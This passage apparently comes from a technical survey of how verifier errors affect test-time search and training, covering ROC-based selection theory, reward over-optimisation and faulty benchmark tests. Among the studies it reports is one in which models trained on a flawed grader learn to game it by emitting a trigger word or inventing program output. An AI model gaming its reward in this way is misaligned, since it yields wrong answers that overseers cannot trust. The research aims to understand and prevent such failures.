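| Change in accuracy after selection | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the judges often accepted the same wrong answers. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting among these judges would not reject them. The overall rates only narrowly met the condition for harm, and the losses on some questions balanced the gains on others.

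On GPQA, most judges rejected most of the wrong answers that an occasional judge accepted, so voting removed a quarter of the false positives. As the success formula predicts, the gain from voting grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. These figures don't include the price of the extra calls.

Each call went to a random judge, so the experiment measured disagreement between models rather than one model's variation from run to run. Nine runs of a single judge would probably agree with each other more and so be less helpful.

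A general formula shows why extra votes stop helping so soon. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates an evaluator's lasting bias from noise drawn afresh at each judgment. If k evaluators' biases have correlation ρ with one another, averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators would. With ρ at 0.9, twelve evaluators do the work of 1.1. Their fresh noise still averages out, to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel's scores become steadier without becoming much less biased. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to the errors of nine judge models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

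### Errors concentrated on a few tasks

Iyengar's formula gave poor forecasts when it used the GPQA judges' average error rates. It predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine calls with 64 candidates, about twice the actual gain of 4.8. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, which a single average for the whole benchmark doesn't capture.

The way errors are spread across tasks can matter a lot. Suppose every task has a solve rate of 0.2 and two verifiers both accept every correct candidate. The first also accepts 5% of wrong candidates on every task. The second accepts no wrong candidates on 90% of tasks, but accepts half of them on the other 10%. Both have an average false positive rate of 5%.

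| Candidates drawn | Accuracy, 5% on every task | Accuracy, 50% on a tenth of tasks | Accuracy on that tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The verifier with concentrated errors has the higher average ceiling because a task's ceiling falls fastest when its false positive rate, f, is low. Raising f from 0 to 5% lowers the ceiling by 17 points, while raising it from 45% to 50% lowers it by about two. When all tasks are equally hard, a given average f therefore produces the lowest average ceiling if every task has the same rate. Random error can be spread evenly in this way, so with one check per candidate, it can lower the average ceiling more than bias of the same average size.

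Someone who works on the badly checked tenth of tasks gets a wrong submission two times in three, however many candidates the search draws, and running the check again returns the same verdicts. The average of 0.93 does not show this failure rate.

With few candidates, it hardly matters how the errors are spread across tasks. Iyengar proves that false positives can lower accuracy by at most n times the average false positive rate, however the errors are distributed. In the example, that limit is 25 points at n = 5, and accuracy falls by five points when the errors are spread evenly and by three when they are concentrated.

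The concentration of false positives also changes how accuracy approaches its ceiling. If f stays above some minimum on every task, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially as n grows. But if f is at or near zero on many tasks, accuracy on those tasks keeps following coverage, and average accuracy can keep rising for much longer. The CodeContests tests followed this second pattern, with false positives concentrated on a few tasks.

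### A grader damaged on purpose

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, directly measured the effect of candidate-level errors. OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, generated 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. An exact grader compared each final answer with the reference answer. Hou then reversed each of the grader's verdicts with a fixed probability, or replaced the grader with a check of only the answer's format.

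Hou chose which verdicts to reverse by applying a hash, a fixed rule that turns text into a number, to each response together with the reference answer and a few settings. An identical response to the same question always got the same verdict, so re-running the damaged grader would not have changed any verdicts.

The table compares the measured accuracy with two calculations from the precision formula. The first uses the average solve rate, 0.209, for every question. The second varies the solve rate between questions according to a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions) that matches both that average and the measured coverage of 0.77.

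| Check | Measured best-of-32 accuracy | Formula, equal difficulty | Formula, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grader | 0.772 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 30% reversed | 0.287 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 50% reversed | 0.211 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Format only | 0.213 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The exact grader selected a correct answer whenever one existed. Reversing one in ten of its verdicts lowered accuracy by 24 points. On a question of average difficulty, about seven of the 32 answers are correct. The noisy grader accepts about six of those and 2.5 of the wrong ones, so a random choice among the accepted answers is right 70% of the time. On a question with only one correct answer, the noisy grader accepts that answer with probability 0.9, along with about three wrong ones, so the choice is usually wrong. The many hard questions bring average accuracy down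 to about 52%, close to the measured result.

Hou attributes the fall to close competition between the top-ranked candidates. That explanation fits numerical scores better than right-or-wrong verdicts, because verdicts leave all the accepted candidates tied. The precision formula accounts for most of the fall without assuming such competition.

A simple majority vote over the 32 final answers, with no grader, scored 0.455. This was higher than the score with 30% of the grader's verdicts reversed, but lower than the score with 10% reversed.

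The format check did no better than choosing at random, even though it measured the format correctly. When the same model answered GSM8K's test questions with the same prompt, practically all of its correct answers had the required format, and so did about 93% of its wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates, t/f, was 1.08. The check made the same error on nearly every wrong candidate, and drawing more samples or repeating the check could not reduce that error.

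### The same grader as a training reward

Hou also used the damaged graders to train the model. In this training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Hou always measured final accuracy with the exact grader.

With the exact grader as the reward, 80 training steps raised accuracy on the test questions from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of the grader's verdicts reversed, two training runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, or 91% and 106% of that gain. When used to select answers, the grader with 10% of verdicts reversed kept only 57% of the gain from perfect selection. With 30% reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the training gain, measured at an earlier checkpoint and on a different set of questions, compared with 14% in selection.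 The format check kept 30% and 16% in training and almost nothing in selection. Hou trained only one model with the exact grader, so the difference between 91% and 106% probably isn't meaningful, but the difference between training and selection is large.

Each submission in selection depends on a single verdict, whereas training combines thousands, with 256 at every step in Hou's runs. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a wrong answer earns an average reward of f and a correct one earns t. The training method compares each answer with the average for its question, which cancels the f that all answers receive and leaves a signal proportional to t − f. With 10% of verdicts reversed, t − f is still 0.8. Selection depends on the ratio t/f, which even a small f reduces sharply.

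The distinction between fresh and candidate-level errors matters for re-checking but makes little difference in training. The model rarely writes the same long answer twice, and it cannot learn which answers will benefit from the hash. Candidate-level errors therefore act like random noise, and papers on training usually call them random.

Random error can still harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a reversal rate of 30%. In another study they cover, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points under a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving far from the original model. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

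Shared false positives can do far more damage in training, because the model can learn to produce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. With a grader without this flaw, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin responses with it, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers did much less harm, leaving accuracy at 82.2%. Shared false negatives mostly slowed learning, because the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. The initial false positive rate did not predict the outcome, since a word that was rare at the start could become common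 during training.

Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so a rare trigger stays rare. If 5% of wrong answers contain the trigger word, f is 5%, and with p at 0.2 the ceiling is 0.83, the same as for random false positives at that rate. This grader is better for selection than one that reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, which has a ceiling of 0.69, but it may be much worse for training. An agent that sees the verdicts on its earlier attempts could discover the trigger during a single search. f would then rise from one attempt to the next, making selection more like training.

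## Choosing the highest-scoring candidate

Some verifiers give scores, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 10 or a program's speed, and the search submits the candidate that scores highest. Under this rule, extra candidates can lower accuracy on a task, which never happens under a pass-or-fail check. Drawing more candidates raises the winning score, so the result depends more and more on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are.

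### The ROC curve

Each cut-off on a score has its own true and false positive rates. Lowering the cut-off keeps every candidate already accepted and may add more, so neither rate can fall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. T(F) is the true positive rate at the cut-off where the false positive rate is F. At the top right of the plot, the cut-off accepts every candidate, and at the left edge it accepts no wrong ones. A score that carries no information about correctness gives the diagonal line T(F) = F.

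The slope of the curve at a given cut-off shows how likely a correct candidate is to score close to that cut-off, relative to a wrong one. If the slope is 20, a correct candidate is 20 times as likely as a wrong one to score there.

For example, a judge might give 10 out of 10 to 60% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones, with lower scores that don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Its ROC curve would run straight from the origin to (0.03, 0.6) with a slope of 20, then straight to (1, 1) with a slope of about 0.4.

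The area under the curve, A, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. With two candidates, accuracy depends only on A and the solve rate p, and equals p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1). The example judge has an A of 0.785, so when p is 0.2, best-of-two raises accuracy from 0.20 to 0.29.

### From the curve to accuracy

With more than two candidates, the whole curve matters. Dorner and colleagues proved that for a single task, accuracy after selection is

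S_n = 1 − (1 − p) n ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)) is the probability that a fresh candidate scores below the cut-off for F.

The integral gives the average probability that a given wrong candidate wins. Let F be the share of wrong candidates that would outscore it. Each of the other n − 1 candidates scores lower with probability ψ(F), so the given candidate beats them all with probability ψ(F)^(n−1). F is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the integral averages over that range. The factor 1 − p is the probability that a given candidate is wrong, and the factor n appears because any of the n candidates could win. With a perfect verifier, the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

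As n grows, ψ(F)^(n−1) shrinks towards zero everywhere except where ψ is close to 1, which is at the far left of the curve. Only the start of the curve then matters. If T(0) = 0 and the curve is smooth near the origin, accuracy approaches

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p),

where T′(0) is the slope at the origin. With p at 0.2 and a slope of 20, the limit is 4/(4 + 0.8), or 0.83. This is the precision ceiling of a pass-or-fail check with t/f equal to 20. For the example judge, the reason is easy to see. Among many candidates, several will score 10, and choosing at random between tied tens is the same as using a check that accepts only tens. If T(0) is above zero, some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, and accuracy approaches 1.

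Dorner and colleagues also proved that more candidates never reduce accuracy if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. A concave curve means that candidates with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores. When answers are either right or wrong, a larger search can therefore do worse only if the verifier scores some candidates above others that are more likely to be correct.

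### Stopping at a good enough score

Rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one reaches a fixed cut-off, needs

1 / (pT(F) + (1 − p)F)

draws on average. If the search accepts only tens from the example judge, it accepts 14.4% of candidates, draws about seven on average, and is right 83% of the time. Best-of-seven with the same judge is right only 58% of the time.

The difference comes from when the two methods stop. About a third of the time, none of the seven candidates scores 10, and best-of-seven still has to submit one of them. At other times the first candidate scores 10, and the remaining six draws are mostly wasted. Rejection sampling stops at the first 10, so it can use those draws in searches that haven't yet produced one.

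Dorner and colleagues proved that for any concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n with the same average number of candidates. The advantage disappears as that number grows, because both methods approach the same limit. But a developer using rejection sampling can control the number of candidates only indirectly, through the cut-off, and the draws are difficult to run in parallel because each one is needed only if the last one failed.

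### Small searches do not predict large ones

The table compares the example judge with two others. All three give uninformative scores below 10 and have an area under the curve of 0.785. The solve rate is 0.2.

| | Lenient judge | Example judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers scoring 10 | 77% | 60% | 57% |
| Wrong answers scoring 10 | 20% | 3% | 0% |
| Accuracy, n = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
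| Accuracy, n = 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy, n = 5 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, n = 20 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Testing with only one and two candidates would show no difference between these judges. With twenty candidates, one judge is right less than half the time and another is right more than 90% of the time.

Testing with a few more candidates doesn't generally show how accurate a large search will be. Dorner and colleagues showed that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 1, and for any n, other verifiers can match its accuracy as closely as desired up to n candidates and then diverge, with one approaching perfect accuracy and another falling towards zero. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall towards zero, but it can still approach 1. Accuracy with few candidates depends mostly on the broad shape of the curve, while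 accuracy with many depends on a small region near the origin that few of the early candidates reach. To forecast the accuracy of a large search, a developer needs to know how many of the top-scoring candidates are correct.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues tested these results with open Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges. Each judge reasoned through an answer and scored it from 0 to 10. In some experiments, the researchers averaged five such scores to distinguish answers more finely. For a small set of GSM8K questions, they drew 1,000 answers per question, estimated each judge's ROC curve, and compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy of simulated searches.

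The predictions were close, and in one case where the error was noticeable, it stayed below one percentage point. The researchers used the same answers to estimate the curves and to simulate the searches, so the close match confirms the formula but doesn't measure how well a curve from one sample would predict results on a new sample. On one question, accuracy was almost the same for every judge up to three candidates and then diverged, much as in the table above.

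They then ran both methods on all the questions in the GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as judges. The theorems apply to one question at a time, but the same patterns appeared in the averages. Rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of candidates, and the gap closed as that number grew. Rejection sampling did better even though the researchers counted a question as wrong if no candidate had been accepted after 25 draws. On GSM8K, the two judges performed equally well with few candidates and clearly differed only with more.

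Real curves are not always concave. The one for Llama-3.2-3B as a judge had some non-concave stretches, although rejection sampling still outperformed best-of-n there.

### A flaw that always gets the top score

Suppose a search for a fast program runs a test suite on every candidate and submits the fastest one that passes. Of the candidates, 30% are correct and 69% fail the tests. The other 1% skip a necessary step that the tests don't check, so they pass, and they run faster than any correct program.

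This search succeeds only if it draws at least one correct program and no flawed ones. The probability of drawing no flawed program is 0.99^n. Subtracting 0.69^n, the probability that every candidate fails the tests, gives

accuracy = 0.99^n − 0.69^n.

The table compares this with choosing at random among the programs that pass.

| Candidates drawn | Fastest passing program | Random passing program |
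|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Both columns use the same tests and programs. About 3% of the programs that pass are flawed, so choosing among them at random lowers the maximum accuracy only to 0.97. When the search chooses the fastest passing program instead, a single flawed one is enough to beat every correct one. With this rule, accuracy peaks at ten candidates, and from 120 onwards the search does worse than submitting one unchecked program.

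The verifier would have an excellent AUC, the usual measure. A correct program outscores a wrong one 98.6% of the time, because only one wrong program in 70 has the flaw. But wrong programs with the flaw outscore every correct program, so the ROC curve is flat at zero until F reaches 1.4% and then jumps to 1. Because its slope at the origin is zero, accuracy approaches zero as n grows.

If the flaw is rarer, accuracy still falls, but it takes more candidates. When only one program in 1,000 has the flaw, accuracy peaks at 0.98 with about 16 candidates and falls to 0.37 with 1,000. A developer who tested this search with 20 candidates per task would probably not notice the problem.

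### Noise makes scores too high but leaves the ranking useful

Random error in a verifier's scores tends to make the highest-scoring candidate look better than it is. Suppose candidate quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the verifier adds independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation to each score. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has an average score of about 3.5, but its true quality averages only about 1.8.

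Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general relation. When the averages are zero and both quality and noise are Gaussian, the expected quality of a candidate with a given score is

score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of a high score's excess over the mean is verifier error. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The chosen candidate's score is therefore a poor estimate of its quality, even when choosing it was right.

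| Candidates drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with noiseless scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

True quality still rises with every row, but the search needs more candidates because of the noise. Choosing the best of 100 candidates by noisy scores gives about the same quality as choosing the best of 16 by noiseless scores.

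Arbuzov writes the average overstatement as √(V(1 − λ)) m_n. V is the variance of the error, including both lasting and fresh errors, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. In this example V is 1, λ is 0.5 and m_100 is 2.5, so the average overstatement is 1.8.

### When noise alone defeats the search

The reassuring result above depends on extreme errors being very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when such errors are not so rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people start optimising for it.

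The paper models a score as true quality plus an independent error, and derives the expected quality of candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then expected quality falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. In this case, a very high score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality or a mix of the two, so it gives almost no information about quality. If the error instead has light enough tails, as Gaussian noise does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises.

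These theorems concern a threshold, not best-of-n. But the winning score in best-of-n also keeps rising as n grows, so the same reasoning should apply. Independent heavy-tailed noise would eventually make the winner no better than a random candidate. The flaw in the speed example made the winner worse than a random candidate because it occurred only in wrong programs.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the whole score, not the error in it. A verifier with a bounded scale, such as 0 to 10, cannot make an enormous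 error, but many candidates may tie for the top score.

Even when errors have light tails, best-of-n search can favor mediocre candidates if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example from the paper, quality has a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one standard deviation of average, about two-thirds of the total, receive noise with a standard deviation of 2, while all other scores are exact. The scores are right on average at every level of quality, but nearly all the very high scores belong to the candidates near the average, because only their scores can be far above their true quality. The search will usually pick one of these candidates, no matter how many it draws.

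### Reward over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of this problem predate most work on test-time compute. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which are trained on pairs of responses to predict which one a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then used the proxies to choose among responses from a GPT-3 model.

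As n grew, the proxy's score for the winner kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here, d² is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the submitted responses from the generator's usual output. R is the improvement over a single response. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, with α setting the initial gain and β the eventual loss. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. This test is less demanding than the range of n suggests, because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 over it.

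The formula peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d depends on the logarithm of n, a small change in the proxy can greatly change the best number of candidates. The peak is at about 1,400 candidates if α/β is 5, and at about 150 if it is 4.

Gao and colleagues recognised that independent Gaussian noise could not explain the fall in the gold score. Such noise reduces the gain, which is partly how they interpreted α, but the gold score would still have risen with the proxy score. They attributed most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and continue to do so beyond the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that the proxy's errors depend on the quality of the response.

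Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger generator did not make over-optimisation worse, since the gold score peaked at almost the same d for generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The experiments used GPT-3 models and measured a simulated preference rather than program correctness, so the values of α and β have no direct use today.

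Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied this question again with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each.

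They found that the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, far more than growth in proportion to M (57.1%) or √M (80.3%). Growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model. The evidence for the square root was stronger for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

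In the theory behind the formula, the amount of data and the amount of search each limit the possible gain, which grows with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large. Once log n reaches log M, further gains require information that the proxy doesn't have. The paper's upper and lower bounds put the useful number of candidates between √M and M, up to constant factors. This gives a reason for the gain to level off, but the bounds alone do not imply that it must fall. A fall requires errors that favour bad candidates, as in the speed example. Pessimistic selection rules are meant to counter these errors by lowering scores that the verifier has little basis for.

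### Search that uses the verifier at every step

The methods so far score only complete candidates. Verifier-guided search scores unfinished solutions and continues only the promising ones. In beam search, a common version, the generator writes several possible next steps, the verifier ranks the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps only the top few. This reduces computation on attempts that have already gone wrong, but it also gives the verifier many more chances to make a harmful mistake.

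*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using the 7-billion-parameter models Mistral and DeepSeekMath. The verifier is either an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, or a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct.

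With one complete solution per problem, beam search did better than repeated sampling, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, but it fell behind with more solutions. On MATH with the outcome value model, repeated sampling caught up at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. The table shows beam search's advantage for DeepSeekMath with this verifier, by problem difficulty.

| Solutions per problem | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
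|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

The search did worst on hard problems, where pruning bad attempts should help most. The losses were even larger when the researchers excluded problems of the tested difficulty from the training data.

Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the verifier. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome value model, the search had at least one partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, but discarded all of these. The search cannot recover from this mistake, because everything it writes afterwards continues a wrong path. Even a small error rate adds up over many steps. If the verifier keeps at least one good path 97% of the time at each of ten steps, the search still loses all of them on about a quarter of problems. Repeated sampling avoids this because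 each attempt starts afresh.

Choosing partial solutions with some randomness, instead of always keeping the top scorers, made the search more likely to keep a good one. The improvement ranged from 1.6 to 11.8 points and was generally larger on MATH than on GSM8K.

These comparisons measure coverage, so repeated sampling never had to use the verifier. A real search still has to choose among the 32 finished solutions, and an imperfect verifier would lose some of the advantage. However, the comparisons counted only complete solutions. Beam search wrote eight possible continuations at each step for every path it kept, so it used much more computation to produce the same number of answers.

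Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how wide a beam search should be. They assume that one of n partial solutions is correct and that its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The verifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong solutions gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from noise, while the single correct one gains nothing on average. Setting this bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates,

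n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

In this version of beam search, each of the k paths kept at one step produces k continuations, so the search compares k² candidates and the maximum useful width is √n̂, rounded down. This width depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. When Δ = σ, the maximum width is 1, which means no search. It rises to 4 at Δ = 2.33σ and 9 at Δ = 3σ.

The derivation supports a weaker claim than the abstract, which describes this width as the point beyond which search degrades performance. It assumes exactly one correct candidate however large n becomes, whereas a generator with a fixed solve rate produces more correct candidates as n grows. With a fixed solve rate, Gaussian noise of equal size on every score gives a concave ROC curve, so best-of-n accuracy never falls. Dalal and colleagues note that their assumption is pessimistic and that wider search may continue to help.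 The formula is better read as a cautious estimate of how wide a search is safe than as a prediction of where accuracy starts to fall.

The experiment compared two verifiers at widths from one to four on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, which covers mathematics, science, medicine and logic. With a process reward model, increasing the width from one to four raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. With perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, the same increase left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9.

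Dalal and colleagues attribute these losses to noise. But if correct steps score higher on average and the noise is independent, choosing the top scorer should still beat choosing at random. A real fall below the accuracy of unguided sampling would suggest a bias, such as a preference for fluent steps that are wrong. The fall may also be partly due to chance, since each result averages only three runs and the standard error for Llama at width four was 3.4 points. Width four took about a week of GPU time for each subject and run, so the researchers did not test whether the process reward model would stop helping at greater widths.

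## Errors in human-written tests and in running them

A developer can usually trace a test suite's wrong verdict on a program to a specific fault in the tests or in the machine that ran them. The table lists the common faults.

| Fault | Random or systematic? | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | Systematic | False positive |
| Test stricter than the task statement | Systematic | False negative |
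| One expected output where several are valid | Systematic | False negative |
| Nondeterministic test | Random, but often only for some candidates | Either |
| Time limit | Random for programs close to the limit, otherwise systematic | False negative if too short, false positive if too long |
| Environment fault | Systematic on a given machine setup | Mostly false negative |

### Missing cases

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a candidate reads:

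```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The suite has three tests:

```python
assert largest([3, 7, 2]) == 7
assert largest([10, 4]) == 10
assert largest([5]) == 5
```

The program passes all three tests, but it starts its running maximum at zero, so for the list [-4, -1] it returns 0 instead of -1. Every candidate with this mistake passes on every run, and a hundred more tests would not catch it if they used only positive numbers.

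Suites this small are common in benchmarks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Python problems in MBPP have an average of 3.1 tests each. In 2023, Liu and colleagues' EvalPlus project kept MBPP's tasks but automatically generated many more tests, an average of 105.4 per task, for an extended version called MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used these larger suites to find the false positives behind their accuracy ceilings.

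Larger test suites also contain errors. EvalPlus users have reported wrong tests and wrong reference solutions for individual MBPP+ tasks. Tests from real software projects also miss cases. According to Zhang, Rajan (2026) audited SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two sets of software engineering tasks, and found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

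### Tests that reject correct programs

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified pairs a bug report or feature request with tests from the change that originally resolved it. The agent never sees these tests. The developers wrote them with their own solution in mind, so a different correct solution may fail them.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

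In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't require. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

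The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full benchmark, and the audit did not examine 362 of the benchmark's problems. If all 82 were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models can pass these tests because they saw the original solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a recollection that the web framework Django had added a parameter of that name. The true positive rate of such a test therefore depends on what the generator has memorised, and it is zero for a generator that has never seen the name and would not think of it.

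A smaller check by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found far fewer false negatives. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found valid patches for only one of them. With so few problems, the true share of such problems could still be as high as 19%. The two studies also measured different things, since OpenAI's reviewers judged whether a problem's tests would reject correct solutions, while the maintainers judged particular patches. A patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong for another reason.

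Some problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. If a problem asks for any shortest route between two points and ten routes tie, a correct program may have only about a one in ten chance of printing the expected one. Other tests use invalid inputs. Many of the benchmark's inputs were made by automatically altering existing ones, and some of these break the problem's rules, for example by including a zero where the description specifies a positive number. Correct programs can behave differently on these inputs.

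Brown and colleagues measured the combined effect by running each problem's tests on the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 had a listed solution that failed. When tests reject correct solutions, drawing more candidates can sometimes still produce one that passes, because different programs may print different valid outputs. Coverage measured with these tests then partly reflects the chance of matching the expected output.

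### Unstable tests, time limits and machine setups

A flaky test can pass a program on one run and fail the same program on another. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite. Some of these tests occasionally failed even the original human fix.

For two problems, whether the test was flaky depended on the candidate. Both involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The human fixes sorted the items and passed every time, but some model-written fixes left them unsorted and passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. Those passes are false positives if users need that order; otherwise, the test is too strict and each failure is a false negative.

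A large search gives such programs many chances to pass. If 25 candidates share a flaw and each has a one-in-ten chance of passing, at least one will pass 93% of the time. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 250 attempts passed. This could have inflated their results, but coverage was similar when they left out the affected problems.

Time limits produce random errors when a correct program's running time is close to the limit, as in the averaging task, where a busy machine caused a timeout. They can also produce systematic errors. A limit set for C++ programs may fail every correct Python solution, because Python usually runs more slowly. If a task requires an efficient program, a long limit or small test inputs will let slow programs pass every time.

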